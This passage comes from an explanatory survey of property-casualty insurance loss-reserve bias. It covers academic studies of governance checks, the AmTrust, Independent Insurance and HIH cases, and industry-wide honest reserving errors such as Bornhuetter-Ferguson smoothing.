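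Eastman tested whether particular motives to under-reserve have less effect when an insurer's auditor and actuary both come from the four largest firms. Among insurers that mainly cover businesses, those rated below A− generally under-reserved, but those that also had both reviewers from these firms showed no significant tendency to do so. At private insurers, chief executives' bonuses were generally linked to under-reserving, but the link was not statistically significant where both reviewers came from these firms.

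These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small sample can easily miss a real link. In three of the five versions of the rating test, the difference between insurers that used the large firms and those that didn't was not statistically significant. Among private insurers that used the large firms, larger bonuses for top executives as a group went with more over-reserving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these firms prevent manipulation.

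Every listed insurer in Eastman's sample used one of the four largest auditors, so any difference among them must come from the actuary or from the kind of insurer that hires an actuary from a large firm.

Gaver and Paterson (2007) found no sign that auditors were more lenient with insurers that provided much of their income. Auditors were stricter with financially weak insurers that were important clients, probably because the failure of a major client while they are still its auditor can bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. An in-house actuary, by contrast, works for only one insurer and is less likely to keep the job after a dispute with it.

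### Boards and audit committees

The board of directors can question the reserve before the insurer publishes it. Eckles and colleagues looked at three features that might make a board less effective: more members than the typical board, a smaller share of outside directors, and a chief executive who also chairs the board. They counted boards with at least two of these features as weaker, and 59 percent of the observations from 1992 to 2000 fell into this group.

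None of the three features had a significant direct effect on reserve errors. This isn't surprising, because managers with a permissive board could under-reserve or over-reserve, depending on what they want. The researchers therefore tested whether weaker boards strengthened the link between pay and the reserve.

There is some evidence that better boards prevent manipulation of reserves. When over-reserving was measured relative to assets, its link to bonuses was about four times as strong at insurers with weaker boards. When it was measured relative to the reserve, the link was about twice as strong at those insurers, but the difference was not statistically significant. From 2001 to 2004 the pattern reversed, and bonuses were linked to over-reserving at insurers with stronger boards but had no significant link at the others. There were only 98 observations in those years, so the reversal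 may be chance. Even so, the evidence is weak, because the result depends on how over-reserving is measured and changes with the period.

Boards usually leave the detailed review of the accounts to an audit committee. Hsu, Huang and Lai (2019), in *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics*, found that insurers set more conservative reserves when this committee was larger, had more members with accounting expertise, and met more often. The result held after they controlled for features of the full board. They also found support for the minimum standards that an expert panel recommended in 1999 on all three points.

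Expertise seems to matter, as it did for auditors. But a cautious company is likely to appoint a stronger committee as well as set a higher reserve. Frequent meetings could also result from reserve increases rather than cause them, because a committee that has found a shortfall will meet more often while the company corrects it. And a conservative reserve isn't necessarily an accurate one. In Weiss and colleagues' sample, healthy insurers were already over-reserved by an average of 3.7 percent of assets, so greater caution would have increased their errors. It would have reduced errors at weak insurers, which were under-reserved by 7.3 percent.

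### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A change in the law should provide a cleaner test than an insurer's choice of actuary, because insurers don't choose the law. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applied to listed companies, in July 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The act required top executives to certify their company's accounts personally, increased penalties for fraud, tightened the rules on auditors' independence and gave boards a stronger oversight role.

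Researchers disagree about what the act did to reserves. Fiordelisi and colleagues found that listed insurers under-reserved less afterwards, with less evidence that financial weakness or executive pay was driving it. Eckles and colleagues also found a weaker overall link between pay and reserve errors, but they call their results preliminary. The later period in their comparison starts in 2001, before the act, and includes a stock market fall and a new rule on how companies share information with investors.

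Weiss and colleagues found that insurers' responses to the act varied with their financial health and whether their actuaries were outside or in-house. In their matched pairs, healthy listed insurers moved toward over-reserving after the act, by 1.6 percent of assets with outside actuaries and 2.3 percent with in-house ones. Weak listed insurers with outside actuaries reduced their under-reserving by 1.3 percent of assets, while those with in-house actuaries showed no significant change. Weiss and colleagues had expected outside actuaries to respond because the act increased the risk to their reputation and their exposure to lawsuits.

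The contrast between the two kinds of actuary depends on the sample. When the researchers used all insurers instead of matched pairs, weak listed insurers moved their reserve estimates by just over 3 percent of assets with either kind.

Ma and Pope (2020), by contrast, found that the act had no effect on the accuracy of listed insurers' reserves. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at the affected companies with the change at others over the same period. The act could still have changed behavior if weak insurers corrected some of their under-reserving while healthy ones over-reserved more. Weiss and colleagues report that errors shrank at weak insurers and grew at healthy ones, and these changes could cancel out in an average.

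The larger difficulty is that reserves across the industry were changing anyway. The average insurer in Weiss and colleagues' sample was under-reserved by 3.5 percent of assets in 2001 and over-reserved by 3.0 percent in 2005. Studies that include only listed insurers, like Fiordelisi and colleagues', can't easily separate the act's effect from this change. Comparing listed insurers with unlisted ones helps, but Weiss and colleagues found that healthy unlisted insurers also changed, in the opposite direction, although the act didn't apply to them, so something else may have been affecting the two groups differently. Unlisted insurers are also a poorer comparison group in later years, because some adopted similar reforms and in 2006 the NAIC extended several of the act's ideas to most mutual and private insurers.

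Together, these studies suggest that listed insurers probably became more cautious after 2002. They provide much weaker evidence that the act caused the change or made reserves more accurate.

### A rule that reduced the gain

From January 2012, SSAP 101, the accounting standard on uncertain tax deductions, made over-reserving less rewarding, whereas most of the checks described so far are meant to detect biased reserves.

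Suppose an insurer adds $10 million that it doesn't expect to pay to its reserve and deducts it from taxable income. At a tax rate of 35 percent, this saves $3.5 million for now. Under the old standard, the insurer had to record a liability for the disputed tax only if a loss was "probable", and it could take the low chance of an audit into account. The new standard lowered the test to "more likely than not", a chance above 50 percent. It also required insurers to assume that the tax authority would examine the deduction and know all the facts. If the expected loss is more than half of the tax saving, the insurer must record a liability for the full $3.5 million. The padding then brings no tax benefit in the accounts, and the paperwork makes the padding easier for the authority to find.

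Cheng, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of SSAP 101 on Loss Provisioning by Property-Casualty Insurers*, studied 6,610 annual observations from 2009 to 2014. They found that loss provisions, the claims expense that insurers record each year, fell by about 5 percent of assets after the new standard.

That figure probably overstates the effect on bias. Provisions also fall when there are fewer storms or accidents, and 5 percent of assets is several times the drop of 0.8 to 1.1 percent that the Lingnan University study found when comparing reserve errors at private and public insurers. The differences between insurers are more informative. Provisions fell more at insurers that were more exposed to the standard. They fell less at listed insurers, family firms and insurers making losses, all of which Cheng and colleagues describe as less aggressive about tax beforehand. The smaller fall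 at insurers making losses is consistent with a tax motive, because an insurer with no profit to shelter has little reason to inflate its reserve.

The most exposed insurers' profits also predicted their later profits better than before, as one would expect if their accounts were now less distorted. None of these insurers chose the standard, although their exposure to it depended on tax positions they had chosen.

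## Court, regulator and inquiry records of understated reserves

Investigators can read internal memos and question the people involved, so they can sometimes establish who changed a reserve figure, what that person told the actuary, and whether anyone objected. Regressions can show only that reserve errors correlate with insurers' motives. The records on AmTrust in the US, Independent Insurance in the UK and HIH in Australia describe three quite different ways of arriving at a low reserve.

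### AmTrust's adjustments at group level

AmTrust Financial Services, a New York insurer that mainly covers businesses, grew from $1.2 billion of premiums in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2015. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what listed companies tell investors, later sued AmTrust and its former finance chief, Ronald Pipoly. The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) describes in detail how the group set its reserve.

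Each quarter, AmTrust's subsidiaries recorded reserves based on actuaries' work. In the US, these reserves were close to an outside actuarial consultant's estimates. Pipoly then received the combined figures, made his own estimates for the group and for each of its main divisions, and adjusted the group accounts to match, which generally lowered the reserve.

Until 2012, Pipoly made the reductions through reinsurance between AmTrust's own companies. A Bermuda subsidiary passed losses to subsidiaries in Luxembourg, and both sides recorded the same amount. He then changed the Luxembourg figure when AmTrust combined their accounts. From 2013, he told accountants to enter lump-sum reductions directly in the group's ledger. The table gives the SEC's figures in millions of dollars.

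| Year | Reduction made that year | Claims expense reported | Accumulated reduction | Reserve reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 31.9 | 327.8 | 31.9 | 1,091.9 |
| 2010 | 62.1 | 471.5 | 94.0 | 1,263.5 |
| 2011 | 96.1 | 678.3 | 190.0 | 1,879.2 |
| 2012 | 73.8 | 922.7 | 263.8 | 2,426.4 |
| 2013 | 74.2 | 1,517.4 | 74.2 | 4,368.2 |
| 2014 | 23.3 | 2,342.6 | 97.5 | 5,664.2 |
| 2015 | 227.4 | 2,682.2 | 325.0 | 7,208.4 |

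The accumulated total restarts in 2013, when the method changed, so the $263.8 million at the end of 2012 and the $325 million at the end of 2015 belong to separate series.

Neither method changed the accounts that the US subsidiaries filed with state regulators, so a researcher using Schedule P would have seen none of these reductions. Most of the US studies described so far rely on Schedule P, so they can miss bias that managers add at group level.

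Pipoly argued that claims would cost less than in the past, mainly because AmTrust was handling more of them itself instead of paying outside administrators. He may have believed this, but the SEC alleged that he didn't understand the actuaries' work well enough to know whether they had already allowed for the same savings, which would mean he was counting them twice.

The pattern of the adjustments also fits his explanation poorly. A lasting saving should reduce costs by a fairly steady proportion, but the yearly reductions ranged from 1 percent of reported claims expense in 2014 to 14 percent in 2011. Changes in the mix of business could account for some of this variation. Pipoly's explanation is hard to check further because he kept no supporting documents, nobody else at AmTrust reviewed his analysis, and the company had no memos, emails or notes from the time explaining it.

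The SEC alleged negligence rather than an intention to deceive. It objected mainly that AmTrust hadn't told investors how it actually set the reserve and hadn't kept proper records or controls. The company and Pipoly settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as the SEC announced in *Insurance Company and Former CFO Charged With Faulty Loss Reserves Disclosures* (2020). Because they settled, no trial tested the evidence. AmTrust agreed to pay a $10.3 million penalty, about 3 percent of the accumulated reduction at the end of 2015. Pipoly agreed to pay about $237,000, made up of a $75,000 penalty and the repayment of gains with interest.

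### Why a range check misses one-sided bias

After choosing the group total, Pipoly checked that it fell within the consultant's range of reasonable estimates, and it always did. But it was also always below the company's initial figures, and almost always below the consultant's central estimate.

A range check measures how far a figure is from the central estimate but ignores the direction. Suppose two insurers both have a central estimate of $1,000 million and a reasonable range of $900 million to $1,100 million every year. Over five years, the first records reserves of $1,040 million, $940 million, $1,020 million, $970 million and $1,030 million. The second records $960 million, $940 million, $950 million, $930 million and $970 million. All ten figures are within the range, but the first insurer's reserves average $1,000 million and the second's average $950 million. A reviewer would notice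 this only by recording whether each figure was above or below the central estimate and comparing several years.

Even then, a one-sided record doesn't prove dishonesty. If AmTrust's figure had been equally likely to fall above or below the initial one each year, independently of other years, the chance of seven low figures in a row would have been 1 in 128. But the years weren't independent, because many of the same claims remain in the reserve from one year to the next, and a manager who sincerely expects cheaper claims will choose a low figure every time. The run shows that something consistently pushed the reserve down. To find out whether the reason was sound, a reviewer would have to check whether the claims later cost less than the actuaries had expected.

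The check also weakens as uncertainty grows. The consultant's range was over $400 million wide in 2013, over $700 million in 2014 and over $900 million in 2015, rising from about 9 percent of the reported reserve to more than 12 percent. If the range was symmetrical around the consultant's central estimate, a reserve could be about $200 million below that estimate in 2013 and still pass, and about $450 million below it in 2015. AmTrust's accumulated reduction for 2015 is well within the $450 million limit, assuming its initial figures were close to the central estimate.

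Fast growth into new business makes claims harder to predict, so an honest actuary will report a wide range, and managers then have the most room to choose a figure within it. Artificially narrowing the range would only penalize honest disagreement. Requiring managers to disclose how far their figure is from the central estimate, and to explain why, would be more useful. AmTrust neither disclosed the difference nor explained it. Pipoly also applied the range check only to the group total, so it gave no assurance about the reserve for any one division.

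### Independent Insurance and the missing claims data

AmTrust's consultant apparently had adequate data, and management then departed from the consultant's estimate. Managers at Independent Insurance, a fast-growing British company, corrupted the data before the actuaries saw it. Independent went into provisional liquidation in June 2001.

Independent's written policy told staff to estimate the likely cost of each reported claim and update the estimate as soon as new information arrived. An outside actuarial firm used these estimates to review the total reserve, and the company published the firm's certificate in its accounts. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, found that the company stopped following this policy in about May 1997. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2008) to Michael Bright, Independent's chairman and managing director, staff kept two sets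 of information off the main computer system. "Reserve increase lists" recorded claims whose expected cost had risen, and "whiteboards" recorded new claims that could be very large.

When staff reviewed existing claims, they entered the decreases on the system and put the increases on the lists. Bright had begun in 1997 by asking for decreases to be entered immediately while questioning whether the increases were valid. Checking bad news more carefully than good news can bias an estimate even if each question is reasonable. By July 1999 the practice was formal, with weekly reports to Bright. According to the first report, the savings were on the system but the deficits were not.

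By April 2001 the lists held £35.3 million of increases and the whiteboards £42.5 million of new claims. The reserve was short by more than these two amounts combined, because Independent based its allowance for unreported claims on its estimates for reported ones. For example, an insurer that expects reported claims to cost £200 million and adds 50% for unreported ones would reserve £300 million. If it left £20 million of reported claims off the system, it would reserve £180 million plus £90 million, which is £30 million too little, even if every later step in the calculation were correct.

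In February 2000 the outside actuaries asked how the same reserving process could have produced such a low figure for 1999 compared with 1998. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2008) to Dennis Lomas, the finance director, records that three days later they pressed him again about low estimates in one part of the business. He told them he knew of no change in how the company set reserves. Bright also signed letters assuring them that the company had made appropriate estimates for all open claims. In October 2000 he told them the company had completed a full review of the claims they were worried about, but no such review had taken place.

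Other checks failed in similar ways. Lomas told the staff who kept the lists that he was including the missing amounts in the total reserve. He didn't tell the in-house actuary, hired in September 2000, about the lists. He also told staff to wipe the whiteboard during a visit by the auditors. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2008) to Philip Condon, the deputy managing director, quotes the trial judge's view that Condon had helped to postpone an internal audit repeatedly to hide the fraud. When the audit went ahead in 2001, it found £25.1 million of whiteboard claims with no reserve.

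In January 2000 Condon complained to Lomas in a memo that many estimates stayed far too low until claims were about to settle. Independent's actuaries had a better chance of catching this from payment records than from managers' answers. They might have found it by comparing each claim's last estimate with the amount paid, although this wouldn't have helped with large claims that had yet to settle.

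Even working from false data, the actuaries calculated a higher reserve than the company held. In 2000 Independent bought reinsurance to fill the gap, and in early 2001 it arranged more. But the reinsurers agreed to the new contracts only if the company signed others that would pay them back. One of these obliged Independent to reimburse any overall loss they suffered, so the deal was meant to be entirely circular. Bright signed four payback contracts on March 2, 2001. Three days later he showed the board only the favorable contracts, and he signed a letter telling the auditors that there were no side agreements.

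Outsiders relied on the actuaries' approval. A rating analyst quoted by Insurance Times said that concern about Independent was growing, but that its actuaries still considered the reserves reasonable. A.M. Best still rated the company A−, or "excellent", after downgrading it on April 20, eight weeks before it collapsed. According to Insurance Times, one bank was advising investors to buy Independent's shares in late March, and Britain's libel laws had discouraged people from talking about under-reserving. Insurance Journal's *Fallout From Independent's Collapse Continues, Regulators Questioned* (2001) reported the FSA chairman's statement that the regulator had learned of the reserve problem in January and told the company to raise capital. The FSA learned of the missing claims only after the attempt to raise capital had failed.

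In October 2007 a criminal court convicted all three executives of conspiracy to defraud by withholding claims data from the actuaries. Bright was sentenced to seven years in prison, Lomas to four and Condon to three. The judge accepted that the fraud had begun "almost imperceptibly and in a relatively minor way". Of the three cases, this one has the strongest evidence of intent, because the memos show that executives knew how much was missing and the evidence was tested in a criminal trial.

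### HIH's dependent actuary and disguised loans

HIH was Australia's second-largest insurer when it went into provisional liquidation in March 2001. The Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group* puts its shortfall at between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion, which made the collapse the largest corporate failure in the country's history. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, investigated the collapse and reported in 2003.

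The HIH Royal Commission blamed the insurer's collapse on chronic under-reserving and poor pricing, among other failures. HIH estimated its outstanding claims at A$3.1 billion at the end of 2000, but later estimates were up to A$4.3 billion higher (Howard 2003, *HIH Debacle*). The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* explains that HIH had charged too little for old policies and had to pay the resulting claims from current income, which could not continue indefinitely.

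HIH's consulting actuary, David Slee, wasn't independent in practice. The company's liquidator called him "almost an employee" and said that HIH provided 70 percent of his work, according to the Australian Insurance Law Association's *Conference issue 2014* (2014). The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervised insurers, later disqualified him. It found that he had used unrealistic assumptions to reach an unreasonably low estimate and had let his independence be compromised, as Insurance News reported in *APRA disqualifies HIH actuary*. A tribunal upheld the decision, which also criticized him for accepting management's data uncritically, according to Insurance News' *APRA disqualification decision upheld*. Studies that compare in-house with outside actuaries would count Slee as an outsider, so they may understate how much independence matters.

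The people who should have questioned Slee's estimates saw little of his work. According to Allan's *The HIH Collapse*, the commission found that nobody presented the actuaries' reports, or even a summary, to the board or its audit committee. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, rated HIH as a client of maximum risk from 1998 to 2001, and its own policies called for a rigorous review of the actuary's reports. But it generally relied on extracts that contained little about Slee's methods, and it hired no expert to assess them. Three former Andersen partners sat on HIH's board, but the commission concluded that the auditor had lacked independence only in appearance.

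Australian rules at the time didn't require an insurer to get an actuary's advice or to add a safety margin to the expected cost of claims. Without a margin, even an honest central estimate is too low about half the time, and the insurer must cover the shortfall from its capital. HIH's capital was weaker than it looked, partly because some of its reinsurance was really borrowing.

The best-documented example is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Burroughs v Australian Prudential Regulatory Authority* (2016), which describes how the insurer FAI hid a reserve shortfall of about A$65 million in 1998, shortly before HIH bought it. A reinsurer, Cologne Re, agreed to cover up to A$65 million of losses for a premium of A$55 million, which left Cologne Re with A$10 million at risk. FAI then agreed to pay another A$12.5 million for six other policies, and promised in a separate letter not to claim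 on them unless both sides agreed. This brought the premiums to A$67.5 million, more than the A$65 million that Cologne Re could have to pay.

Cologne Re had therefore taken on no risk, and FAI should not have treated the contract as reinsurance. Treating it that way overstated FAI's profit by about A$35 million. FAI kept the contract, the six policies and the letter as separate documents so that an auditor who saw only the contract couldn't tell that they cancelled out. Before agreeing to the final terms, Cologne Re had reviewed FAI's files and estimated the shortfall itself. HIH bought FAI without being allowed to inspect its books, and according to Howard the purchase eventually cost HIH about A$590 million.

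HIH then used similar contracts of its own. In its accounts for June 30, 1999, it recorded a gain of A$92.4 million from reinsurance that it didn't agree to until August 25. Without that gain, its reported profit of A$52 million would have been a loss of A$40 million.

When HIH's majority shareholder sold its stake in 1998, a table in the offer document showed how past claims estimates had developed, publicly revealing the company's earlier under-reserving for the first time. Investors still applied for more shares than were on offer. Publishing such data, as US insurers do in Schedule P, helps only if somebody acts on it.

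APRA also had some warning. By early 2000 it suspected HIH of using reinsurance to smooth profits, according to Padula (2005) in *The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, HIH and the NAB (A)*. But APRA had legal power only over the group's Australian insurers, and HIH gave it misleading documents. In October 2000 the APRA manager in charge still thought HIH could meet its solvency requirements. HIH's bank had meanwhile asked for a special review by the accountants Ernst & Young, who couldn't judge whether HIH was solvent because HIH denied them the books of individual companies in the group (Insurance Journal, 2001).

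The commission found more mismanagement than fraud. It said that HIH was not a case of "wholesale fraud or embezzlement", and attributed most of the possible misconduct to a wish to cover up growing problems. *Report of the Royal Commission into HIH Insurance* (Bailey, 2003) notes that the commission still referred 56 possible breaches of the law to the authorities, and some of those involved later went to prison. The commission also found that HIH's managers were often "flying blind" because the company's information systems were so poor, so they may have deceived others about a shortfall whose full size they didn't know.

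### What changed and who could have seen it

The three companies altered different parts of the process, so a check that might have worked at one would have failed at another.

| | AmTrust | Independent | HIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was altered | The judgment: the finance chief lowered the initial figures | The data: managers left out claims and increases | The margin: low estimates left little cushion, and reinsurance hid the shortfall |
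| Position of the outside actuary | Gave a central estimate and a range | Asked good questions but had false data | Depended on HIH for most of his work |
| Who could have seen it | Accountants who made the entries, or anyone comparing the reserve with the central estimate each year | Claims staff and managers who received the lists | The auditor, if it had examined the actuary's full reports |
| How long it lasted | Seven years of accounts, 2009 to 2015 | About four years, 1997 to 2001 | From before the 1998 share sale until 2001 |
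| Result | Settled allegations of negligence | Convictions for fraud | Inquiry blamed mainly mismanagement, with some convictions |

A second actuary working from the same data would probably not have caught the problem at Independent, but could have helped at HIH, where the assumptions were unrealistic. At AmTrust, the existing consultant's central estimate was enough to reveal the gap. An independent review was useful only where the reviewer had accurate data and managers had to respond to the result.

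In all three cases some people inside the company knew what was happening. FAI's reinsurance manager wrote in January 1998 that he wanted only deals that would cause no trouble with auditors, but less than four months later he drafted the secret letter on his superior's instructions. At Independent, the judge noted that one senior manager had pleaded with Condon to act and had felt obliged to resign.

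### Why discovered cases are unusual

These records can't show how often insurers understate reserves, because only discovered cases leave records. Investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, and an understated reserve may never cause trouble if claims turn out to be cheap.

Suppose 100 insurers each expect to pay £100 million in claims but record £95 million. Half of them then pay £90 million, and the other half pay £110 million. The lucky insurers finish with £5 million to spare, so nobody investigates them. The unlucky ones are each £15 million short, and investigators find all 50. The investigators have still missed half of the biased insurers, and bias caused only £5 million of each shortfall they found, while bad luck caused the other £10 million.

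This selection problem especially affects the HIH and Independent cases, since both insurers failed in 2001, around a time when many insurers' reserves were proving too low. The AmTrust case is less subject to it because the company did not collapse, although the case still came to light only because the SEC investigated.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how a company worked. Independent's executives needed claims staff to keep lists, and the resulting memos helped convict them. Pipoly worked alone and left no record of his reasoning, so investigators could say little about his intentions. The different outcomes therefore depended partly on how much each company wrote down. Prosecutors also have to meet a higher standard of proof than a regulator suing for negligence.

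Zakolyukina's five-year detection rate of about 14 percent is for executives outside insurance. If the same rate held for insurers, there would be six undetected cases for every one that came to light. Detection could be even rarer for reserves like AmTrust's, which stayed within an actuary's range. Over-reserving is less likely still to appear in these records. It leaves policyholders better protected and rarely bankrupts anyone, so few people other than the tax authorities have a reason to take it to court.

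## Industry-wide reserve errors and honest misjudgment

Independent Insurance and HIH both failed in 2001, when many insurers that had committed no fraud were also discovering that they had reserved too little. Shared errors like these are the best evidence that much reserve error is honest. Insurers differ in their tax bills, bonus plans and financial strength, so their motives should bias their reserves in different directions in any one year, whereas an unexpected rise in court awards makes all their reserves too low.

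### The shortfall of the late 1990s

*The Ignorance of Crowds* (Cifci, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the US industry's first estimates of each year's claims with its estimates nine years later. For accidents in 1999, the first estimates were too low by 17 percent in commercial car insurance, 24 percent in workers' compensation and 27 percent in "other liability", which mainly protects businesses against lawsuits. In these three lines, the first estimates for 1997 to 2001 were more than $30 billion too low.

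Outsiders were also slow to see the size of the problem. In June 2003 the investment bank Cochran, Caronia estimated that commercial insurers needed another $13 billion to $20 billion in reserves for those years. Its managing director said the rate of deterioration had surprised the firm, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial P-C Reserves Could Be $20 Billion Deficient, Study Says* (2003). The bank had no reserve of its own to protect, although it presumably relied on insurers' published figures.

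Not every insurer had set its reserves too low. Petrelli and Koestler, of the rating firm Demotech, examined the mid-2003 accounts of 2,569 insurers. The twelve that most increased their reserves for earlier years' claims added $3.7 billion, but the net increase for all 2,569 was only $2.5 billion, so the others together reduced theirs by about $1.2 billion. But these figures cover only six months, and insurers had already added about $22 billion in 2002, according to A.M. Best figures in Canadian Underwriter's *U.S. insurers take capital beating for 2002* (2003). The Demotech figures also combine all types of insurance, so a $1.4 billion reduction at the car insurer State Farm offsets increases in liability reserves elsewhere.

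One finding from the period is harder to explain as honest error. The reinsurance broker JLT Re studied 30 large insurers and reinsurers and found that, on average, they reduced their reserves for earlier years in every quarter of 1999 and 2000, according to Carrier Management. By 2000, claims from 1998 and 1999 were already getting worse. JLT Re was encouraging insurers to buy cover against reserve shortfalls, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The insurers' delay in raising reserves could have come from slow estimation methods or from managers who wanted to support weak profits.

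### Two decades of favorable development

The direction then reversed. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 2025 was the 20th year in a row in which US insurers, as a group, lowered their estimates of old claims. Luck probably doesn't explain such a long run. Insurers may have over-reserved out of caution after the earlier losses, or to postpone tax, but we can't tell which from the industry total.

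Errors in opposite directions also partly offset each other in the total. Workers' compensation made up at least 90 percent of the net reduction in each of the six years before 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Workers’ Comp Reserve Releases Top $5 Billion Again but Carry Less Weight* (2026). Liability reserves, meanwhile, were proving too low. After insurers published their 2023 results, A.M. Best expected them to keep adding to reserves for accident years 2015 to 2019, Carrier Management reported. In April 2024 William Wilt, president of the analysis firm Assured Research, told Insurance Journal that insurers had made up much of the shortfall for 2016 to 2019.

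A bigger correction followed in 2024, when insurers raised old estimates by $9.98 billion for "other liability" insurance sold on an "occurrence" basis, which covers events during the policy period however late the claim arrives. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *US liability lines report significant adverse reserve development in 2024* (2025) puts the median yearly increase for 2015 to 2023 at about $2.6 billion. The 2024 increase was 6.6 percent of the reserve for that line, by the figures in Milliman's *US casualty insurance 2024 financial results*, while insurers cut their workers' compensation reserves by 4.3 percent.

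### Reserves in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how much insurers revised their estimates of old claims during 2025 in the main lines of insurance, in billions of dollars. The figures come from NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026). A positive number means the estimate rose.

| Line | Revision in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Other liability (occurrence) | +7.3 |
| Commercial car liability | +1.8 |
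| Commercial multi-peril | +0.7 |
| Product liability (occurrence) | +0.4 |
| Homeowners | −4.1 |
| Damage to cars | −5.3 |
| Personal car liability | −6.5 |
| Workers' compensation | −6.7 |
| All lines | −20.0 |

More than half of the $7.3 billion increase in other liability was for accidents in 2021 to 2023, so the problem has shifted to newer claims. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, said that commercial liability losses worsened in the first half of 2026, according to Insurance Business' *P&C industry's best half in years hides a casualty problem*.

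Outside analysts disagree about whether the remaining reserves are adequate. Assured Research estimated that the industry's reserves were $20.7 billion too high at the end of 2025, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. It estimated that reserves were $12.0 billion too high for personal car liability and $12.5 billion too low for other liability (occurrence). A.M. Best estimated that the industry was $0.8 billion short at the same date, according to Reinsurance News. The two estimates cover slightly different claims because Assured Research leaves out accidents before 2012 and A.M. Best includes old asbestos and pollution claims.

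Each firm has also revised its own estimates substantially. Assured Research estimated that the industry was $5 billion under-reserved at the end of 2019 and $28 billion over-reserved a year later, mainly because of the pandemic, according to Insurance Journal's *Industry Loss Reserves Redundant by $28 Billion* (2021). AM Best revised its estimate for the end of 2024 by almost $10 billion. The gap between the two firms' estimates for 2025 is about 2 percent of the industry's $1.03 trillion in reserves. If analysts with no reserves of their own to defend can differ by that much on the whole industry, a 2 percent error at one insurer is very weak evidence about its honesty.

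### Why honest estimates go wrong together

Insurers blame much of the liability shortfall on "social inflation", which the NAIC defines as claims costs rising faster than general inflation because of more lawsuits, broader definitions of liability and larger jury awards. A rise in awards affects every open claim, whichever year the accident happened, so an insurer's estimates for several years can turn out too low at once. Unexpected changes can also make estimates too high. Wilt attributes the recent over-reserving in car insurance partly to safer cars and to drivers who don't report small claims.

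Changes inside an insurer cause errors too. The actuaries' *Property and Casualty Practice Note* (2010) lists changes in a company's operations and mix of business among the things that alter the number and cost of claims. The usual methods rely on history, so they can miss these changes. For example, suppose an insurer has normally paid 25 percent of a year's claims by December, so it estimates the total by multiplying payments by four. This year it grew fast and sold most of its policies in the autumn, so its claims are newer and it has paid only 20 percent. If the claims will cost $200 million, it has paid $40 million and will estimate a total of $160 million.

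Small insurers make larger errors relative to their reserves because they have fewer claims to average. Priest (2026), in *Portfolio-aware scenario transfer of reserve movements*, studied 117 syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, from 2015 to 2024. In the fitted model, a syndicate with £67 million of reserves typically revises them by almost twice as large a share as one with £500 million.

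These causes explain why an estimate misses, but not why a whole industry keeps missing in the same direction. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which US insurers use alongside the chain ladder, could explain that. It starts from an expected loss ratio, meaning the share of premiums that the insurer expects to pay out in claims:

estimated total = paid so far + (1 − 1/*F*) × expected loss ratio × premiums

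*F* is the product of the chain ladder's development factors, so 1/*F* is the share of claims that insurers have normally paid by this age. Suppose an insurer collects $500 million in premiums, expects to pay 60 percent of that, or $300 million, in claims, and normally pays a quarter of its claims by the end of the year. Court awards then rise, and the claims will cost $400 million. By the end of the year, the insurer has paid $100 million.

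The chain ladder multiplies the $100 million by four and gets the correct total of $400 million. Bornhuetter-Ferguson adds three-quarters of the expected $300 million to the $100 million and gets $325 million. If the insurer uses each estimate as its expectation for the following year, and costs stay at $400 million, its next two estimates are $344 million and $358 million. It has under-reserved three years in a row and must later raise every estimate, although nobody deliberately lowered one. Competitors who use the same method and start with the same expectation will make the same errors.

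The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method is still sensible for a single insurer. If a $5 million claim settles early, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate rises by only $5 million, while the chain ladder estimate rises by $20 million. Early and late settlements average out across a whole industry, but a mistaken expectation that every insurer shares does not.

Cifci and colleagues tested this on US data from 1993 to 2018. Insurers' reported estimates closely followed the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method. The table compares the typical error in those estimates with the error from a simple chain ladder on payments, in percentage points of premiums.

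| Line | One insurer, reported | One insurer, chain ladder | Industry, reported | Industry, chain ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | 39 | 50 | 11 | 8 |
| Commercial car liability | 30 | 33 | 8 | 5 |
| Other liability (occurrence) | 50 | 71 | 16 | 15 |

The reported estimates were more accurate than the chain ladder for individual insurers but less accurate when added up across the industry, though only slightly less in other liability. The published version, *The impact of income smoothing on accounting aggregates* (2026), concludes that smoothing is rational for each company but distorts the industry benchmarks that insurers use to set prices and reserves. Managers who want steady profits would also favor smoothing, so the finding doesn't prove that insurers' motives are honest. But an honest actuary would have reason enough to smooth, because it makes estimates for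 individual insurers more accurate.

### How competition spreads optimism

Suppose five insurers bid for a policy whose claims should cost $100. Their honest estimates are $90, $95, $100, $105 and $110, and each adds the same margin. The customer buys from the cheapest, which records $90 in its accounts. The recorded estimate is too low even though the average estimate was right, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

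The other four may then cut their prices to keep their customers, which can lower their reserves too. If the insurer with $500 million in premiums charges the same customers 10 percent less and still expects to pay out 60 percent, its expected claims fall from $300 million to $270 million, although the risks haven't changed. The right ratio is now 67 percent, but to use it the insurer would have to admit that the price cut has removed much of its profit.

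*Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) tested whether honest differences in information explained the low prices of the early 1980s. If so, inexperienced insurers should have charged less, grown faster and later raised their loss estimates more. The alternative explanation was moral hazard, in which some owners may knowingly charge too little and report low reserves to hide it, because they can lose only what they invested and state guaranty funds protect many customers if the insurer fails.

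The data from 1980 to 1982 showed large forecasting errors across the industry, which supports the view that losses surprised insurers in general. But moral hazard better explained the differences between insurers. Inexperience generally made no significant difference, while insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers grew faster and later raised their loss estimates more. Harrington and Danzon interpret this as evidence that reinsurance helped to conceal low prices. Fast-growing insurers also have honest reasons to buy reinsurance, so the result is only suggestive.

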